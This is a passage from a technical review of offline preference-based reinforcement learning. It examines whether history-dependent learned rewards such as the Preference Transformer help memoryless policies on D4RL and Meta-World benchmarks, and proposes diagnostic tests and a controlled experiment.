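The arm scores are success rates. The other scores are returns on the task's own reward, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

On these tasks, a memoryless policy can learn from a history-dependent reward without severe damage from the mismatch between the two. Policies trained on PT's reward performed nearly as well as those trained on the task's own reward in locomotion, and came fairly close in AntMaze.

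It is less clear that memory produced PT's advantage. The LSTM reward also has memory, but it did worse than the memoryless reward on the robot arm and only slightly better in AntMaze. Its whole advantage in AntMaze came from one of the four logs, where it scored 62.88 and the memoryless reward scored 31.13. PT also differs from both alternatives in size and in the importance weights it uses during fitting.

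The locomotion average also depends heavily on a single log. On hopper-medium-replay, the stored experience of a partly trained hopper, the memoryless reward scored 11.56 and PT scored 84.54. That log accounts for about 18 points of PT's 21-point lead in the locomotion average. On the two logs of a walking robot, the two rewards' scores differ by less than 2 points.

Kim and colleagues attribute the large gap in AntMaze to context, such as the ant's direction of movement. They instructed the judges to mark down an ant that had fallen over or was heading away from the goal. But the ant's orientation and speed at a single moment should reveal both, so a reward without memory could in principle represent them.

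The authors also compared the trained ants directly by watching pairs of anonymised trajectories, skipping pairs in which both ants failed equally. They more often preferred the ant trained with PT. This comparison usefully supplements the scores because it measures what people wanted, not just the task's own reward. It can't show whether the ants would have done better with a memory.

### Labels that require no memory

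Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a scripted judge, a program that always picks the clip with the higher total task reward. The task reward depends only on the current state and action, so a correct learned reward doesn't need the earlier steps of a clip. PT still scored 50.00 in AntMaze, compared with 26.31 for the memoryless reward and 38.97 for the LSTM.

Most of this gap came from two logs with varied starting points and goals. On one of them, the memoryless reward scored 4.25, while PT and the LSTM scored 68.13 and 67.00. On the two logs with hand-picked goals, PT scored only 1 or 2 points higher than the memoryless reward. In locomotion, the LSTM scored highest at 85.56, followed by PT at 80.10 and the memoryless reward at 79.60.

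Kim and colleagues suggest that PT uses the history to produce a better-shaped reward. For example, a reward that rises as the ant approaches the goal is easier to learn from than one that appears only at the goal. If so, the same effect may explain part of PT's advantage with human labels. (The paper isn't entirely clear about the scripted judge in AntMaze. It describes the task reward as zero away from the goal, but explains one scripted choice by saying that the ant was closer to the goal. Either version needs only the current state.)

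IQL also limits what PT's memory can contribute, because it averages PT's rewards over the logged histories. A reward model without memory that produced these averages directly would lead IQL to nearly the same values, though PT may be better at finding a good reward.

### Giving the policy the previous reward

The nearest thing to a direct test of policy memory is Kim and colleagues' additional experiment, in which IQL's policy and value functions also received the predicted reward from the previous step. The average scores fell with both reward models:

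| Reward and tasks | State only | State and previous reward |
|---|---|---|
| PT, AntMaze | 49.35 | 37.79 |
| PT, locomotion | 83.72 | 76.91 |
| LSTM, AntMaze | 24.29 | 19.96 |
| LSTM, locomotion | 70.98 | 51.92 |

Exceptions occurred on hopper-medium-expert, a log that mixes expert and mediocre behaviour, where PT's score rose from 68.96 to 79.84 and the LSTM's from 38.63 to 55.80. Both rises could easily be due to chance, because scores on this log varied by about 30 points from run to run. For PT, the standard error of the difference is about 16 points, larger than the rise. Some of the falls are much clearer, such as PT's drop from 42.38 to 25.63 on one of the large mazes, with a standard error of about 4 points.

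The drops in performance don't show that memory harms a policy, because the previous reward may reveal little about the past and the IQL settings were tuned without it. The extra input may also have hurt performance in its own right. In the log, the previous reward reflects how well the logged agent was doing, which helps predict its next action. The new policy produces different rewards when it runs, so it may face combinations of state and previous reward that are missing from the log. A control in which IQL received an irrelevant extra number would measure how much of the drop comes from having an extra input. A fairer test of memory would give the policy the LSTM's full hidden state, as Early and colleagues did on their own tasks, and tune the algorithm separately for each set of inputs.

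The scores also favour the memoryless version, because they measure a task reward that doesn't depend on history. A policy that used its memory to satisfy the judges more closely might not score any higher.

### Does a double backflip need a memory?

Kim and colleagues trained a hopper to do two backflips per jump using 300 comparisons. This looks like stronger evidence, since no existing task reward describes the behaviour. An agent trained on a memoryless reward failed to learn the double backflip.

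Whether counting the rotations requires a memory depends on what the state contains, which Kim and colleagues don't specify. In the standard simulated hopper, the state includes the torso's angle. This angle keeps growing after a full turn instead of resetting to zero, so it shows how many rotations the hopper has made. If Kim and colleagues used that version, a reward computed from only the current state could differ between the first flip and the second.

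Even if the angle restarted at each turn, the policy might be able to tell the first flip from the second. The hopper's vertical speed is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so it distinguishes the flips if the hopper completes the first while rising and the second while falling. This may be why the policy could perform the trick, assuming that it saw only the current state, like the policies in the offline experiments.

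The memoryless reward may have failed for a reason other than its lack of memory, such as a network that was harder to fit to 300 comparisons. For the backflip, Kim and colleagues used a larger PT than in their other experiments, with three causal layers instead of one. They present the result as a demonstration, with videos, and don't report a success rate over repeated runs. The result shows that people can teach a hopper to backflip through PT, but it is weak evidence that the backflip needs a history-dependent reward.

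### Better tuning for a reward without memory

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, call it "theoretically inconsistent" to combine a history-dependent reward with IQL, which assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Their own method removes the separate reward model. It uses the fact that, for a fixed policy, the values determine the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] .$$

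They insert this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust $Q$ until the implied rewards fit the human comparisons. The comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards, so they fix it with a penalty on large rewards. Without the penalty, the score on hopper-medium-replay fell from 73.57 to 10.41. Since $Q$ depends only on the current state and action, the implied reward has no memory, which removes the mismatch with the policy.

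This makes the method consistent, but the reward can still be wrong when history matters. Suppose a judge at the junction prefers the episode "key, door" to "door". The reward for "door" appears in both sums and cancels, so the comparison only implies that "key" should have a positive reward. The penalty then pulls the reward for "door" to 0. The best policy for these rewards fetches the key forever and earns no true reward. Any reward without memory has the same problem with this comparison, whichever method is used to fit it.

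On the benchmarks, however, rewards without memory did well. Hejna and Sadigh used Kim and colleagues' human comparisons for the locomotion and robot-arm logs. Their method scored higher than PT on five of the eight logs, with less than a tenth of the parameters. They also built their own memoryless reward model for IQL and tuned it carefully. It too beat PT's published scores on five logs, and its averages were higher in both groups:

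| Reward used with IQL | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, Kim and colleagues' version | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| PT, Kim and colleagues' version | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| No memory, Hejna and Sadigh's version | 87.8 | 79.7 |
| No reward model, Hejna and Sadigh's method | 79.1 | 79.3 |

The two memoryless reward models differ by 25 points in locomotion, which is more than PT's original lead. Besides the tuning, Hejna and Sadigh's version trained on shorter pieces cut from the judged clips. This works only for a reward without memory, because cutting off the start of a clip can change a history-dependent model's rewards for the remaining steps.

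The comparison is somewhat unfair to PT. Hejna and Sadigh copied its scores from the earlier paper instead of giving it the same tuning, and they ran five seeds where Kim and colleagues had run eight. They also left AntMaze, where PT's lead was largest, out of these comparisons. On hopper-medium-replay, their memoryless reward still trailed PT, 70.20 to 84.54, and varied by 35 points between runs. The comparison does show that most of PT's lead in locomotion did not depend on memory, since a reward without memory could close the gap.

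### Reruns with crowdsourced labels

Uni-RLHF is a benchmark that adds comparisons from crowd workers to the standard logs. *DPR* used it to compare a memoryless reward, a transformer reward and a new diffusion-based reward. It trained three offline algorithms on each reward and reported the results alongside the scores Uni-RLHF had recorded for the memoryless and transformer rewards.

Uni-RLHF reported average scores of 73.3 for the memoryless reward and 69.1 for the transformer, using IQL on nine locomotion logs. In the rerun, the printed averages are 72.7 and 71.5. But the transformer's nine individual scores average 75.7, so one of the printed numbers must be wrong. The table therefore doesn't show which reward did better, though the two are close either way.

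The scores also change a lot when different people run the same comparison. On hopper-medium-replay, the transformer reward with IQL scored 22.65 in Uni-RLHF's records and 88.77 in the rerun. This difference alone shifts the average over nine logs by 7 points, more than the gap between the two rewards. With another algorithm, TD3BC, the transformer's printed average fell from 71.8 in the old records to 51.8 in the rerun. In the rerun, the transformer reward still scored higher than the memoryless reward, by about 6 points with TD3BC and about 5 with a third algorithm, CQL.

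The diffusion reward did better than both. Its two versions averaged 78.8 and 79.3 with IQL, although they score each state and action without any history. *DPR* states that the reason for this advantage is unclear. Tu and colleagues also found that a transformer reward gave lower and less stable scores than a reward without memory. On these logs, how a reward model learns seems to matter more than whether it uses history.

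Memoryless policies remain the usual choice in this line of work. For example, *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy as a function of the current state and passes the learned reward to IQL. The reward has no memory either, so the two match. *OPRIDE* instead changes which clips people compare and lowers the discount factor where several value estimates disagree.

### Replacing the reward with a policy that sees the past

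Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Reward* that a reward of one number per step can convey too little about what people want, especially in tasks that depend on history. Their method, OPPO, therefore learns no reward.

OPPO first trains an encoder to compress each logged trajectory into a vector, and a policy to reproduce the trajectory from that vector. It then uses human comparisons to find a target vector that lies close to the vectors of preferred trajectories and far from those of rejected ones. When the policy runs, it receives this target vector as a description of the behaviour people want.

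With Kim and colleagues' human labels, OPPO's scores on four locomotion logs totaled 382.2, compared with 334.9 for IQL with PT. On four robot-arm logs, the totals were 355.3 and 298.7. But OPPO's policy is a transformer that predicts each action from a sequence of earlier steps, whereas IQL's policy uses only the current state. Because the two methods differ in reward, learning algorithm and policy memory, the comparison can't show that the reward limited the scores of IQL with PT.

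The junction example suggests that the policy's input matters more. OPPO's target vector stays the same for the whole episode, so a policy that received only $J$ and this vector would have the same input on both visits, however much information the vector contained. A policy that also receives its earlier steps can tell the visits apart, but it could earn the full 0.9 with an ordinary scalar reward too.

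Kang and colleagues also ran a comparison in which both policies could see the past. They trained a Decision Transformer on a memoryless reward learned from scripted labels. Its scores on nine locomotion logs totaled 683.0, against 717.7 for OPPO, a difference of about 4 points per log. With the true reward, the Decision Transformer reached 714.5. When the policy has a memory, very little of OPPO's lead can be attributed to the reward, and some of that may come from errors in the learned reward rather than from its being a single number.

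OPPO's advantage doesn't hold on every kind of data. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, retested it on logs from agents that had explored without a task. On four tasks with a walking robot, OPPO averaged 247.5 out of a possible 1,000, while OPRL, a method that fits a reward model, averaged 253.8. On four tasks with a four-legged robot, OPPO averaged 569.3 and OPRL 631.1, and on four that steer a point to a goal, the averages were 24.1 and 337.5. OPRL had the advantage of choosing which clips to compare. OPPO learns by reproducing logged trajectories, which puts it at a disadvantage when few of them are good. A program produced the labels by comparing true returns, so this retest doesn't cover the history-dependent tasks for which Kang and colleagues expected a reward to be inadequate.

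## Why benchmark scores rarely settle the question, and tests that can

Kim and colleagues' memoryless agents scored nearly as well in locomotion with a Preference Transformer (PT) reward as with the task's own reward. This doesn't show that the mismatch is harmless, because an agent can score well without acting on the history-dependent part of the learned reward. The benchmark's score doesn't depend on history, and an agent trained on some of its logs can score well even when the reward labels have nothing to do with the task.

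### Scores that ignore history

The standard locomotion logs come from D4RL, a public collection for offline reinforcement learning. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the hopper's task reward as

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{hopper is up}] + \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.001\,\lVert \tau \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\Delta x/\Delta t$ is its forward speed and $\tau$ the torque it applies. Every term concerns a single step, so a policy with a memory can't beat the best memoryless one.

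Suppose the judges wanted the hopper to alternate long and short jumps. A history-dependent reward could represent that preference, but a memoryless policy might be unable to satisfy it. If the policy still hopped forward quickly, its benchmark score wouldn't drop.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in 15 D4RL logs with three kinds of wrong label: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained five offline algorithms on each version and scored the policies on the true reward.

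On hopper-medium, a log from a mediocre hopper, the algorithm ATAC scored 84.8 with the true reward. It scored 94.0 with every reward set to zero, 92.3 with random rewards and 91.5 with the negated reward, while plain imitation scored 53.3. The negated reward penalizes the hopper for every step it stays up, but the hopper trained on it stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the log.

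Part of the explanation is pessimism, the penalty that many offline algorithms put on actions that lead outside the log. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), this lets a learner compete with any policy that the log covers well, even if the log covers other policies badly. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem. With $\tilde r$ for the labels, it is

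$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{(s_t,a_t)\ \text{outside the log}\}\Big] = 0 .$$

The rest of the explanation lies in the data. A hopper's episode ends when it falls, so a policy can stay within the logged data for long only if it keeps the hopper from falling. In hopper-medium, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. The reward labels hardly matter if every policy that stays within the logged data is good.

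This applies to history-dependent rewards because a memoryless learner in effect receives the behaviour-averaged reward $\bar r_D(s,a)$, which is another function of state and action that may be wrong. On a log like hopper-medium, a pessimistic learner would probably score well whatever that average was.

The effect disappears when a log contains many ways to survive. The half-cheetah, a simulated runner, is one example because its episodes never end early. With wrong reward labels, most algorithms did no better there than imitation. On the medium-expert log, ATAC's score fell from 91.5 with the true reward to between 41.0 and 46.4 with wrong labels.

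Most of the experiments with learned preference rewards used Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), for which the picture is less clear. These are its scores on the four locomotion logs that Kim and colleagues used:

| Log | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 26.7 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 109.2 | 77.9 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 94.5 | 53.6 |
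| walker2d-medium-replay | 57.7 | 0.7 | 15.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 19.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 111.0 | 28.0 | 106.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 103.0 |

On walker2d-medium-expert, zeros do almost as well as the true reward, so a good score there is very weak evidence about any learned reward. The low scores on the two replay logs are weak evidence that the reward matters, because when Li and colleagues used the wrong labels, they also deleted the final step of every episode that ended in a fall. The third column shows that this deletion alone ruins IQL's scores on those logs, even with the true reward.

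ATAC gives a cleaner comparison on hopper-medium-replay because deleting the falls barely affects its score there. It scored 99.4 with the true reward and the falls removed, and between 48.1 and 77.2 with wrong labels. So the reward matters on the log that produced most of PT's lead in locomotion. That lead probably reflects a better reward, but the reward may be better for reasons other than its memory.

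Li and colleagues also used the true score to choose the settings separately for each log and each kind of label, so even the agents with wrong labels benefited slightly from the true reward.

With a zero reward, all of IQL's value estimates should settle at zero, which gives every logged action the same weight, so the policy imitates the log. On the junction's demonstration log, that earns 0.41, more than the 0.34 that IQL earns from the correct reward with its locomotion settings. Repeating the IQL calculation with the negated reward, which is −1 for "door", gives a policy that chooses "key" 69 per cent of the time and earns 0.51, almost the memoryless maximum. Negation happens to reverse the learner's false preference for "door", so pessimism isn't the only way for a wrong reward to produce a good score.

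### Logs on which the reward matters

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had already noticed the problem. They replaced D4RL's rewards with zeros or with the log's average reward. On hopper-medium-replay, an algorithm that imitates logged actions with weights, much as IQL does, earned 1,046 with the true rewards, 955 with zeros and 1,127 with the average. (A positive constant isn't an empty label for a hopper, since it pays for every step before a fall.)

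They then looked for tasks on which trivial labels clearly hurt performance. They found five, including two mazes and a traffic-merging problem, but none of the hopper logs qualified.

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new logs for this purpose in Meta-World, a simulator of robot-arm tasks. They recorded agents' experience during training and stopped when the agents succeeded about half the time. Averaged over their eight tasks, IQL succeeded 86 per cent of the time with the true reward, 10 per cent with every reward set to zero, 9 per cent with random labels and 0.3 per cent with the negated reward.

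Li and colleagues also made Meta-World logs by recording a scripted controller, with and without added noise, and ending each episode as soon as the arm succeeded. These logs gave nearly the opposite result. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82 per cent of the time with the true reward and 92 per cent with the negated one. Sensitivity to the reward therefore depends on how engineers collect the log and when they end episodes, not just on the simulator. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports something similar in job scheduling, where logs of random solutions lost their advantage if the reward no longer matched the objective.

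On Choi and colleagues' logs, PT had no overall advantage over a memoryless reward. With 500 comparisons, IQL averaged 40.9 per cent success with PT and 40.4 per cent with the memoryless reward. With 1,000 comparisons, it averaged 38.7 per cent with PT and 43.8 per cent with the memoryless reward. Choi and colleagues' own method places clips in ranked lists instead of comparing separate pairs, and changes the formula that links rewards to choices. It reached 74.8 and 82.9 per cent with a memoryless reward.

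But a program made these comparisons by applying the task reward to 25-step clips, so the labels contained no history dependence for PT to learn. Researchers can use the logs to detect an inaccurate reward, but not to test whether a policy needs memory. Early and colleagues' Charger and lunar lander tasks do require memory, but their agents learned by interaction instead of from a log. A benchmark for the mismatch would need tasks that require memory and agents that learn from a log.

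### Swapping the history

Engineers can measure how much a learned reward depends on history without training any policy, because they can run the reward model on whatever history they like:

1. Find two logged episodes that pass through nearly the same state.
2. Keep one episode from that state onwards, and replace its earlier steps with the same number of steps from the other.
3. Run the reward model on the original and the spliced version, and compare the rewards for the steps they share.

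The shared steps are identical, so any difference in their rewards comes from the earlier steps. Matching the states keeps the spliced history plausible, and matching the lengths keeps a transformer's position encodings the same. Stitching produces the same kind of join, so the test also shows how many steps after a join pass before the stored rewards become correct again.

A convenient summary is the share of the reward's variance that remains once the state and action are known:

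$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid s,a)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(r)} .$$

It is 0 for a deterministic memoryless reward. At the junction with $p = 0.5$, it is $0.125/0.1875$, or two thirds.

The result depends on which histories the test includes. In the junction's demonstration log, every "door" follows a "key", so $S$ is 0. But if we delete the trip for the key, the reward for the same "door" drops from 1 to 0. Some of the histories should therefore come from the trained policy, since those are the ones it will encounter. Early and colleagues' four handwritten trajectories in the Key task were a small test of this kind, and one of them exposed the drift in their LSTM.

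A small spread is reassuring because the earlier bound limits the loss to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, though a test on sampled histories only estimates $\varepsilon$. A large spread is harder to interpret. If the history raises the reward of every action by the same amount, the same action still has the highest reward at that step, although TD learning may still fail to credit whatever caused the rise. The test also can't determine whether people want the dependence, so someone has to watch both versions and judge them.

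### Comparing TD and Monte Carlo values

TD learning and Monte Carlo estimation disagree about the value of "key" at the junction, and Allen and colleagues turned this kind of disagreement into a test. Their λ-discrepancy is the distance between the action values that TD(λ) gives for two settings of λ:

$$\Lambda_\pi^{\lambda_1,\lambda_2} = \left\lVert Q_\pi^{\lambda_1} - Q_\pi^{\lambda_2} \right\rVert .$$

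In practice, they use the root-mean-square difference over the observations and actions that the policy $\pi$ produces. At the junction, with λ set to 0 and 1, the values of "door" agree and those of "key" differ by

$$\frac{\gamma(1-p)^2}{1-\gamma p} .$$

This is 0.41 at $p = 0.5$, so the λ-discrepancy is about 0.29.

Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero for every policy if each observation can come from only one hidden state. They also prove that if any policy has a nonzero discrepancy, all policies do except a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen policy will have one with probability 1.

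Both theorems apply even when memory affects only the reward. Allen and colleagues require a Markovian state to predict the next reward as well as the next state, and their hidden state can contain anything, so we can take $(s,m)$ as the hidden state and $s$ as the observation.

In Han and colleagues' example with two starting states, the exceptional policy is the uniform random one, which unfortunately is a policy an engineer might well try first. If the agent picks the action that suits the first starting state with probability $q$, Monte Carlo estimation values that state at $\gamma q$, while TD values it at $\gamma/2$, so the two agree only at $q = 1/2$.

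The test misses some problems entirely. In Allen and colleagues' Parity Check task, the agent sees two colours in turn and then has to go up or down depending on whether they match. Neither colour predicts the reward by itself, so the discrepancy is zero for every policy. Memory matters only for the reward in this task, so the test could likewise miss a learned reward's dependence on history. This is easy to fix, because adding almost any randomly chosen one-bit memory to the agent's input makes the discrepancy appear.

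In a T-shaped maze, the discrepancy grew as Allen and colleagues hid more of the state. They also used it to train a recurrent agent on four large tasks, including versions of Battleship and Pac-Man, by giving the agent two critics with different λ and penalising the difference between them. Over 30 runs per task, this agent did better than an ordinary recurrent agent and a memoryless one. None of the tasks had a learned reward, so nobody has yet shown how well the measure works on a noisy reward model.

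To apply the test to a learned reward, engineers should run the memoryless policy and label the new episodes it produces. An old log is unsuitable if the demonstrator had a memory, because the theorems assume a policy that sees only the observations. On the junction's demonstration log, TD estimates the junction's value as 0.91 and Monte Carlo estimates it as 0.95. The demonstrator's memory causes this gap, since the log would be exactly the same if the door always gave a reward of 1.

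Critics can also disagree because they haven't finished learning or because the environment itself has other hidden information. A useful check is to give both critics the reward memory $m$. If the gap between them closes, the missing memory was probably the cause.

However, the gap between TD and Monte Carlo estimates doesn't measure lost return. In Han and colleagues' example with states A to D, the two estimates for $a_1$ differ, yet a memoryless policy that always chooses $a_1$ is optimal. A large gap is a reason to distrust the critic, but weaker evidence about whether the policy needs a memory.

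### Statistical tests of the Markov property

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, offer a test that needs only recorded data. Let $X_t$ be the state and action at step $t$. One model predicts the next state from $X_t$, and another predicts the previous pair $X_{t-1}$ from $X_t$. If the process is Markovian, the past contains no further information about the future, so the errors of the two models should be uncorrelated:

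$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(e^{i\mu\cdot s_{t+1}} - \varphi(\mu \mid X_t)\right)\left(e^{i\nu\cdot X_{t-1}} - \psi(\nu \mid X_t)\right)\right] = 0 .$$

Here $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are the two models' predictions. With enough values of $\mu$ and $\nu$, the complex exponentials let the test detect any form of dependence, not just linear dependence. Shi and colleagues draw these values at random, repeat the calculation for longer gaps in time, and reject the Markov property if the largest correlation is too big. Under the Markov property, the average is zero even if only one of the two models is correct, which makes the test less sensitive to fitting errors.

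When the reward depends on history, the states alone pass this test, because the reward's memory never affects the environment. Engineers have to include the reward $r_t$ along with the next state $s_{t+1}$ when they run the test.

Even then, the test would miss the dependence at the junction if it were run on each episode separately, because it uses only steps that have a predecessor, and in a junction episode every such step comes after a trip for the key. Joining the episodes into one long sequence solves this, because a "door" then gets a reward of 1 after a "key" and 0 after the previous episode's "door".

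Shi and colleagues also use the test to decide how much history a policy needs. They add past steps to the state one at a time until the test no longer rejects. At the junction, the procedure should stop after one extra step, because the previous action determines the bit. In the Key task it might never stop, since the agent may have collected the key any number of steps ago, so a recurrent memory would be a better choice. On simulated and mobile-health data, policies that used the selected history had the highest estimated value in almost all cases.

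The test assumes that a fixed policy chose the actions from the current state alone, so logs from human demonstrators can violate this assumption. It also measures statistical significance rather than the size of the dependence, so with enough data it will reject even when the dependence is too small to matter. If engineers can run the reward model themselves, swapping histories is simpler and more informative. The statistical test is more useful when they have only recorded scores, such as a person's step-by-step feedback.

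### A controlled experiment

None of these tests measures how much return an agent loses because of the mismatch. Measuring this loss requires an experiment that varies the reward and the policy separately. Engineers would fit one memoryless and one history-dependent reward to the same human judgements, then train two agents on each. One agent's policy and critic would receive only the state, and the other's would also receive the reward memory. The second kind of agent should get the same memory input with both rewards, so that the extra input can't explain a difference between its results on the two.

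Each input also needs a zero-reward baseline that treats final steps the same way as the other runs. The returns below, from the junction, show why. They are for IQL with its locomotion settings, on the demonstration log and on a log from a policy that chooses each action half the time. The memoryless reward is 1 for "key" and 0 for "door", which could result from fitting it to the single judgement that "key, door" beats "door".

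| Reward | Demonstrations, state only | Demonstrations, state and bit | Random log, state only | Random log, state and bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Memoryless | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| History-dependent | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.79 |

On the demonstration log, an agent that receives the bit earns 0.9 whichever reward we use, because the log contains only the correct action for each value of the bit. Without the first row, we might credit the history-dependent reward for that success. The random log does reveal the reward's effect, because there the bit helps only when the reward depends on it.

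Engineers should tune each cell separately, trying the same number of settings in each. They should choose the settings using a small set of human judgements that they don't reuse, because the benchmark score ignores history.

Each final policy should get two scores. The first is its return under the history-dependent learned reward, computed on new episodes generated by that policy. The second comes from people who did not supply the training judgements and don't know which agent they are watching. They should watch whole episodes, because a three-second clip can leave out the event that matters.

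| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Every agent scores close to its zero-reward baseline | The log determines the behaviour, so the experiment can't compare the rewards |
| The history-dependent reward does better, but policy memory adds nothing | The reward is easier to learn from, and the mismatch costs little on this task |
| Policy memory helps only with the history-dependent reward | The mismatch was costing return |
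| Policy memory helps equally with both rewards | The policy needed a memory for another reason, such as copying a demonstrator |
| The state-only agent does worse with the history-dependent reward than with zeros | The labels mislead the learner, as in the junction's demonstration log |
| The learned return rises, but people's judgements don't | The policy exploits errors in the reward model |

The second result could also mean that the agent failed to use its memory. To rule that out, the experiment should include a task like Charger, where memory is known to help.

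The third result needs more runs than such experiments usually have. It compares two differences, so its standard error with $n$ runs per cell is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores between runs in each cell. On hopper-medium-expert, Kim and colleagues' scores varied by about 30 points. With their eight runs, the standard error would be 21 points, and reducing it to 5 would take 144 runs per cell. A task whose scores vary less would be a better choice.

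If policy memory does help, training another agent whose critic receives the reward memory but whose policy doesn't can show why. Any improvement over the state-only agent comes from better value learning, and any remaining gap to the agent with full memory comes from the limits of a memoryless policy.
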